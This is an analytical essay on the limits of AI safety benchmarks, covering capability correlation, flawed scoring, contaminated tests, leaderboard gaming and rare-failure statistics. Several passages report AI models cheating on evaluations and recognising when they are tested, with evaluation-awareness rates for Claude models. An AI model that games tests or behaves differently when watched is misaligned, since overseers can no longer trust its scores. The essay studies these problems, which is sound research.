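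A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. Perhaps stronger models are less likely to repeat misconceptions, in which case people who rely on them benefit. But the correlation undermines a developer's claim to have done something for safety beyond making the model stronger. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will not go away as models grow. They also point out that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. A judge who gave out marks at random would also produce a low correlation.

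### What later studies found about capability

The 2024 analysis covered models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, so its exact figures may not hold for current ones. Later work supports the general concern, but its findings are more mixed.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory study by independent researchers, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of them, R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The researchers compared the results with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.71 when they scored R-Judge by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they scored the same answers by the share of safe records that the model recognised as safe. The choice of models also mattered, as the second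 correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models rather than twenty. This is a reason for caution about any such correlation, including those from 2024.

R-Judge's official score has a stranger weakness. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe is therefore right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record, which gives it

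F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, another of the four, gives an agent harmful tasks and awards a high safety score if it completes little of them. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 with 0.89. In R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so some of that 0.89 may come from harmful tasks the model attempted but could not complete.

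Shaik and colleagues found a similar effect in 26 small models of the kind people run on phones and other devices. On HarmBench, the GPT-4o judge gave the middle mark of 0.5 to 55% of replies from 16 of these models. On the shorter and blunter Simple Safety Tests, it gave that mark to 6% of replies. The judge gave middle marks disproportionately to incoherent replies and replies to complicated prompts. Under this rule, a model that answers everything with gibberish scores 0.5, which is higher than the score of a model that firmly refuses 40% of harmful requests and complies with the rest.

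The researchers then recalculated the rankings with other values for the middle mark, or without those replies. A model's rank on HarmBench varied over a range of 7.4 places on average, compared with less than one place on Simple Safety Tests. The researchers suggest multiplying the score by the share of replies that got a clear mark. This would give the gibberish model zero, the same as a model that complies with every harmful request, which doesn't seem right either. Their other suggestion, to publish the share of unclear replies next to the score, is better. Larger models give far fewer unclear replies, at least on AIR-Bench, so this problem mostly affects small ones.

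### The same model under different conditions

Evaluators usually reach a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while most people use a chat window. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They used both the API and the ChatGPT website, with web search on and off, and asked every question three times in each condition.

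| Share of correct answers | API | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Turning on search lowered accuracy in every comparison, and on SafetyBench it reversed whether the API or chat scored higher. The differences between API and chat on BBQ are small enough to be due to chance. The averages also hide a lot of inconsistency. In the chat window with search on, the model changed its answer across three attempts on 21% of the BBQ questions.

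Encarnación and colleagues go further and argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. They may well be right, but their evidence is thin. The model declined to answer only six times in the whole study, on four BBQ questions about age, religion or ethnicity, and declining a quiz question is barely a guardrail. The stronger result is that a safety score applies to a particular way of using the model.

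Most benchmarks cover only a small part of how people use AI systems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 143 of the safety benchmarks they reviewed (68%) rely on a single prompt and a single reply. Such a test would miss a model that talks someone out of seeing a doctor over twenty messages.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked tests

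Two audits of coding benchmarks suggest that these troubles don't come only from the vagueness of "safety" and that even tests with checkable answers can be unsound. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real problem in an existing software project, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024 to weed out faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised people to stop relying on the benchmark.

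OpenAI examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026), a brief news summary, many of these tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure further improvement.

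The audit's other finding was *contamination*, which means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to handing out the exam and its solutions beforehand. Whale Alert reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the exact original fix for some tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the function name that the instructions left out, so it can pass tests that a correct solution written from the instructions alone would fail.

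OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, it published an audit of that benchmark too and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. By then the leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Careful testing by other groups does not necessarily catch such errors. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, publishes SWE-bench Pro results on its dashboard of AI progress. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS checked its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is a sensible way to find faults in the harness, but a broken task will give the same wrong result in both places.

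Safety benchmarks are probably more exposed to both problems. Developers usually can't run a program to reveal a wrong mark, and many of the prompts are public. A developer could train a model to refuse those prompts, deliberately or by accident, which would raise its score even if it still complied with the same requests when they were reworded. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recommends that benchmark makers encrypt their test items or tag them with a unique identifier that lets developers find them and remove them from training data. Reusing old test items makes contamination more likely, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

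*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. Recurring themes include contamination, gaming and poor construct validity. Because the review covers only studies that were critical of benchmarks, it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### What a safety score can support

Safety scores are more useful for narrower claims. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models give in to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Models that completed less of the harmful agent tasks also tended to resist the jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though with only 19 models the true figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Still, the two tests are quite different and gave similar results, as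 expected if both measure compliance with harmful requests.

The evidence supports comparing models on a named behaviour under named conditions. For example, it supports the claim that "through the API, with search off, GPT-5.3 Instant gave the intended answer 88.5% of the time on a sample of 203 SafetyBench questions", and a buyer could compare this with the result for another model tested in the same way. The evidence does not show that GPT-5.3 Instant is "88.5% safe". Even the narrow claim applies to ordinary use only if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

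Safety scores can also reveal gross failures. The prompts in Simple Safety Tests are short and obviously dangerous, so disputes about what counts as harmless hardly affect them. The test is now too easy to rank the best models. But if most models pass more than 90 of the 100 prompts and a new one passes 60, sampling error cannot explain the gap. Something is clearly wrong with either the model or the marking, and the developer can find out which by reading the 40 failed replies. The developer would learn much less from a perfect score, because a hundred blunt requests cannot rule out rare failures or show how the model handles disguised requests.

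## Why do measurable outputs dominate the rankings?

Benchmark scores support only narrow claims about safety, yet tests of ability dominate the public rankings. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, notes that the vast majority of evaluations by the best-known evaluators, including Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, test reasoning, coding, mathematics or multimodal tasks such as interpreting images. There are at least four reasons: strangers can repeat a test cheaply, companies work on what is rewarded, outsiders trust numbers more than experts' judgement, and scores are useful in advertising and politics.

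### Tests that strangers can repeat

Machine learning researchers use shared tests partly because of an earlier funding crisis. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote scathing assessments of machine translation and speech recognition, and American funding for both shrank. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, the US defence research agency DARPA resumed funding in the mid-1980s, and its programme manager Charles Wayne needed protection against Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit". Wayne had all the funded groups work on the same task with the same data, and a government standards laboratory scored the results.

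In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the *common task framework*. It needs public training data, a group of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they have not seen. Once these exist, adding another entry takes little effort. The competitors don't have to trust one another, and a funder can see progress without understanding their methods.

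Inspecting a company has none of these advantages. The assessor needs the company's consent and has to read internal documents and interview staff. The next assessor must repeat this work and may reach a different judgement. Even the Future of Life Institute's experts had to rely on what companies had published or volunteered.

Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron independently ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had used a setup that raised o1's score, which Reiter thinks might be defensible but makes comparison with other systems meaningless. Cuadron didn't need OpenAI's cooperation because the benchmark was public and outsiders could use the model. There is no comparable test for someone who doubts a company's claim that its safety committee reviewed a launch.

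Repeatability is a weaker explanation than it used to be, because many newer benchmarks keep their questions or answers private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Readers have to trust the firm that runs it, much as they would an inspector.

### What companies are rewarded for

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), showed how rewarding one part of a job can damage another. Its opening example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both can be right, because the reward affects how teachers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

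A small example in the spirit of their model shows how this could happen in an AI company. Let *m* be effort on measured work, such as raising benchmark scores, and *u* effort on unmeasured work, such as looking for dangers that no test covers. Suppose the company's cost is

C = (m² + u²) / 2 + 0.5mu

In a simple model, an AI developer receives a reward of *b* for each unit of measurable output, *m*, and 1 for each unit of unmeasurable output, *u*. Customers and investors can't see *u*, so the reward for it must come from somewhere else, perhaps the staff's conscience or the fear of an accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay.

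The company adds each kind of effort until the last bit costs as much as it earns:

b = m + 0.5u

1 = u + 0.5m

Solving the two equations gives m = (4b − 2)/3 and u = (4 − 2b)/3, as long as b is between 0.5 and 2. The last column of the table assumes that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to society.

| Reward *b* | Measured effort *m* | Unmeasured effort *u* | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
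| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When *b* rises from 1 to 2, unmeasured effort falls from 0.67 to zero, even though the company cares about it just as much. This happens because the term 0.5mu makes each unit of unmeasured work harder the more measured work the company is already doing.

The best reward for measured work can be lower than the work's value. If society valued *u* at 1.5 per unit and the company still felt only 1 of that, the best *b* would be 0.75. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result for a builder who divides attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and care and courtesy, which the customer can't. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to speed.

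All of this assumes that the two efforts compete. If they help each other, so that the last term of the cost is −0.5mu, then raising *b* from 1 to 2 increases *u* from 2 to 2.67. Some safety work probably helps capability, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and better at office tasks. But a search for rare dangers before launch uses engineers and computing hardware that could have gone into the next model, and may delay the launch. For that kind of work, the assumption of competition seems more realistic.

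Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from other industries. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual performance was hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. This evidence fits the theory, but it concerns how firms write contracts, and we can't tell from it how far benchmarks have drawn effort away from safety in AI companies.

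One remedy, based on the model, is to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A separate safety team is one way to do this. It protects its members from being judged on benchmark scores, but the leadership still has to divide money and hardware between the teams, and the same incentives apply to that decision.

### Law schools and army engineers

Rankings can be hard to ignore, even for people who think little of them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They interviewed administrators, academics and others for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Many interviewees thought the rankings were a poor measure of a school but changed their own schools to suit the rankings anyway, because applicants, alumni and university presidents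 took them seriously.

Schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high admission test scores, which counted in the ranking, and so had less for students in financial need. Other changes affected little beyond the reported figures. Some schools put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes that the ranking ignored, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs so they could report them as employed.

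The rankings also partly confirmed themselves. One component was a survey in which academics and lawyers rated schools across the country, including many they barely knew, and some respondents drew on earlier rankings. Espeland and Sauder call it *reactivity* when people change their behaviour because they are being measured. Interviews can't establish how much of each change at the schools was due to the rankings rather than other pressures, but they are good evidence of what deans believed they had to do.

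The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals turn to strict calculation when they lack the authority to get outsiders to accept their judgement. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers also calculated, but they could rely more on their own discretion because they belonged to a secure and respected elite.

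AI developers are more like the Corps. Their safety experts may be excellent, but they work for a company that wants to sell the model, and few customers or legislators can judge their work. A score seems to avoid the need to trust these experts because it follows a fixed rule. Somebody still had to choose the tasks and the weights, but that discretion is harder to see than an inspector's. If Porter is right, the demand for scores should weaken where the public comes to trust a body of inspectors, as it largely trusts those in aviation.

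### Scores as advertising and as policy

Companies also choose which scores to show. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

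This is some evidence against the idea that benchmarks dominate because they allow comparison. If developers mainly wanted their models to be comparable, they would presumably report the same tests. Some of the variety has an innocent explanation, since 28.1% of the benchmarks were published in 2025 and rivals may not have had time to adopt them. But Baack and colleagues also found that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they reported for their own models. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a programming test.

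The history of Humanity's Last Exam suggests that doubts about validity have little influence on these choices. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in launch announcements came after that report.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, harm or safety. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually put the results of such tests, so their finding covers what companies advertise rather than what they test.

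Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It looked for results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and other aspects of responsible AI, so each group had 63 possible results. Developers had reported 36 of the capability results and 5 of the others, including three for Claude Opus 4.5.

A developer with a blank entry may still have done safety testing. According to Stanford HAI, these companies test internally but rarely publish the results on shared benchmarks. A developer that used a newer safety test would also have a blank entry. Some of the gap exists because these properties are hard to measure, since a fairness test for a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic. That explanation is weaker for jailbreak resistance, which matters for almost any public model. Developers still differ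 widely in whether and how they report it, so some of the gap is probably due to their choices.

The same score can also serve several purposes. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that companies use evaluations as marketing, offer them as governance tools, and cite them as evidence for or against regulation. They argue that the language of "standards" makes these uses look more legitimate than they are. In other technical fields, experts and affected parties first agree on a standard, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation often comes first and takes the standard's place, and the company selling the product may have designed it.

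Abdu and Jacobs's essay is more convincing about how companies talk than about whether the talk works. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told the Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. They treat this as an argument for delaying regulation, but Amodei also said the money was needed to make testing and auditing effective, so he may have just wanted better tests. Abdu and Jacobs don't reject evaluation themselves, but they want standards to be agreed before the tests, with the public represented in setting them.

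### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

*Goodhart's law* describes what happens once people have a reason to raise a score. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy, where officials had hoped to steer the economy using statistical relationships involving the money supply. He observed that such a relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded the law into its usual modern form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

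The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about social programmes. *Campbell's law* is that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The law therefore covers damage to the work itself, as well as the loss of information described by Goodhart's law.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating. The marks became useless as evidence of what her pupils knew, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Spending lessons on leaked answers also makes the teaching worse, which is Campbell's point.

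We can't tell from either law how quickly or how much a benchmark will become less informative once developers start to target it. It may remain informative for years or become useless in a month, so we need evidence about each case.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena was one of the most influential AI leaderboards of 2025. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Willison (2025) remarked in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

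*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it launched Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates the score even if the versions are equally good, because the highest-scoring version will usually also have been the luckiest.

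The researchers also argued that large companies got more of the Arena data. Google and OpenAI models each received around a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% between them. To see how much the data could help, they trained a model with and without it and tested the model on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. Its win rate rose from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix.

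LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes several objections:

- Any developer may test private versions, and the policy had been public since March 2024.
- The claim that private testing could add 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this shrinks as new votes arrive.
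- ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so a gain there is not a gain on the real leaderboard.

LMArena did not deny that Meta had tested 27 versions. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Eleven points is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against an equally strong opponent, a rating has a standard error of about six points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would then be rated about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure.

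The complaint isn't only about luck, because if the versions really differ, private testing finds the one that Arena voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, meaning that the developer has adapted the model to the test without making it better in general. New votes remove luck but can't settle this disagreement, because they come from the same kind of voters. The ArenaHard experiment partly supports the critics by showing that a developer can gain a lot on Arena-style questions by training on Arena data, but it didn't measure how much companies gained on the site itself.

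Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Does AI make the problem worse?

Gasser and colleagues use the term *measurement trap* for the way a measure becomes less reliable once it is targeted, and argue that the trap is unusually hard to avoid in AI. They say that benchmarks feed directly into the reward that a model learns to maximise, so the model can adapt to them without any human planning it. A teacher, by contrast, has to study a test and decide how to prepare pupils for it.

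The evidence Gasser and colleagues cite only partly supports this. They point to GPT-4, whose training data accidentally included material from several benchmarks, but that contamination came from data collection, not from the model learning while it was tested. A model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary benchmark run, so they are wrong to suggest that models generally learn from an evaluation while it is running. They also cite evidence that models can recognise tests, which is a serious problem but a different one from having been trained on a test's score.

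That claim fits better where developers train models on automatically marked tasks. A model attempts a programming task, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever passed. If the checker has a loophole, training can reward the model for using it before anyone notices. A benchmark with the same kind of checker may then reward the same trick. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests looks like what such training might produce, although METR's results don't show what caused it.

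So AI probably does make measures decay faster. But Gasser and colleagues don't provide evidence for the stronger claim that public benchmarks routinely serve as the training reward with no human in between. Their comparison with schools also leaves out that an evaluator can write new questions and test exactly the same model on them, as Recht and colleagues did with image recognition. This makes AI easier to check than schooling, because pupils can't go through school again with a different exam at the end.

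Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows it still works. This seems sensible, though replacing tests more often would make it harder to compare models over time.

### Why scores are still worth having

Without scores, people would often have to rely on a company's reputation and its own account of its work. Manheim accepts that developers teach to the test, but he thinks even a bad evaluation gives some information if its users know what was tested. He also thinks policymakers are far better off with such an evaluation than with no evidence. He mainly wants developers to say exactly what they tested and how.

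Scores also help newcomers. Few people outside the field had heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could check the model's results without trusting the company. Chatbot Arena gives unknown developers a similar chance by hiding the models' names until people have voted. A panel that grades companies can't easily hide their names, because its members know whose policies they are reading.

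Even the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depended partly on the leaderboard's openness. Most of the two million contests that Singh and colleagues analysed came from the leaderboard's public data, and they submitted their own models to see how private testing worked. Outsiders could therefore find faults in the ranking and argue with its operator about how large those faults were. They can seldom do the same with a company's internal safety review, because the evidence usually stays inside the company.

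## Which safety properties resist measurement, and why?

Outsiders cannot check some safety properties because companies keep the evidence private. Other properties would be hard to measure even if companies shared all their files, for various reasons.

| Why the property resists measurement | Example |
|---|---|
| Failures are too rare to appear in tests | A harmful reply once in a million conversations |
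| Testing changes the behaviour | Honesty in a model that can tell a test from real use |
| People disagree about what the word means | Fairness in a lending system |
| The conditions do not exist yet | Behaviour with tools that nobody has built |
| An organisation rarely has occasion to show it | Willingness to delay a profitable release |

### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails in an unknown share *p* of its uses, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance that every test comes out clean is

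(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean tests, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

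A model that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure can still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. If people use it a million times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the evaluator can't tell from these tests. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one of them fails, the evaluator needs about 470,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

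A large developer can collect 300,000 short replies from a model. But 300,000 agent tasks of eight hours each would take 2.4 million hours, or 100 days with 1,000 copies of the model running at once, and somebody would have to mark the results. The 3/n bound on the failure rate also assumes that the marker notices every failure. If the marker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

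Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

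Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around this. One is to record how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first bug fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

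The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

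Engineers could easily miss a weaker dependence. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that their failures would coincide about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. If the failures actually coincide once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see it happen. An AI developer who adds a filter to a model that already refuses most harmful requests faces the same difficulty. If each lets through one request in 1,000, the two together would let through one in a million only if their failures were independent, and an unusual wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

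Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident we can be in a program that has run for some time without failing. If we start with no opinion about its reliability and it has run for *t₀* hours, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Anyone who claims much more than this needs other grounds for confidence.

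Littlewood and Strigini looked for such sources and found them weak. If a developer's method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all *n* previous projects, and we again start with no opinion, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new project is just like the old ones. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the program, which may not match the world it runs in. Combining a good record with clean tests helps, but not by several orders of magnitude.

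They did not claim that extremely reliable software is impossible. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this by running many copies for a long time, after they had already decided to use them. The usual target for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, explicitly excluded software faults. For software, regulators relied instead on how developers wrote and checked it.

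These arguments only partly apply to AI. A single bad reply from a chatbot is usually much less serious than a plane crash, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be good enough for many uses, and testing can verify that rate. Butler and Finelli also conceded that engineers can establish very high reliability for a system if it receives few inputs and they can test it much faster than real time. This exception could cover a model that answers one important question a day, but a popular chatbot gets far too many questions.

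### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Unlike most conventional programs, a language model can give a different reply each time it receives the same request, so a tester can repeat a "safe" request to estimate how close it is to failing.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests, none using a jailbreak, to five small or medium-sized open-weight models. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. A test with one reply per request would not have shown how many requests could produce a harmful reply, or that the two models differed.

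*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic, used this kind of information to predict failures that had not yet appeared. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the researchers found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

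Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7% |

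Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set. They tried this on automatically written queries that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give false reassurance. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

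A factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but rather coarse for deciding whether a release is safe. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

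Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this needs only a little more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli would probably have objected, because they warned that a model that works at moderate reliability may not work at extreme reliability, where nobody can check it. The regular pattern on the plot is better evidence than a test without failures alone, but the objection still seems right for the largest deployments.

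Another approach makes each sample more informative. Angell and colleagues altered a model to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered copy, and corrected for the change. If the copy is 200 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/200 of a failure. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled only from the original model and concentrated on half-written replies that seemed more likely to turn out badly. Both methods use the model's internals, so an outsider who can only send questions to a company's model cannot apply them.

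### Behaviour that changes under test

If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and a larger sample does not solve this. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, by asking the model whether it is being tested, or by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while working.

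*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 rates below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The last row is from *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the technical report a developer publishes with a model).

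| Model | Mentioned it unprompted | Recognised tests when asked | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to a third of runs in tests for scheming | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rose from 20% to 80% during training | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | About 29% of transcripts |

Because the tests differ, only the two Opus models can be compared directly, and between them the two measures moved in opposite directions. Someone counting only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. Donnelly and colleagues therefore treat the rate of such mentions as a lower bound. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers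 honestly, which nobody has verified.

Methods for using a model's activations to tell whether it has recognised a test are still unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods on a model built so that they knew when it had recognised a test, and none consistently did better than chance. Anthropic may do better with its own models, but the 29% is still a rough estimate. Anthropic describes test awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always expressed, and introduces more detailed measurements of it.

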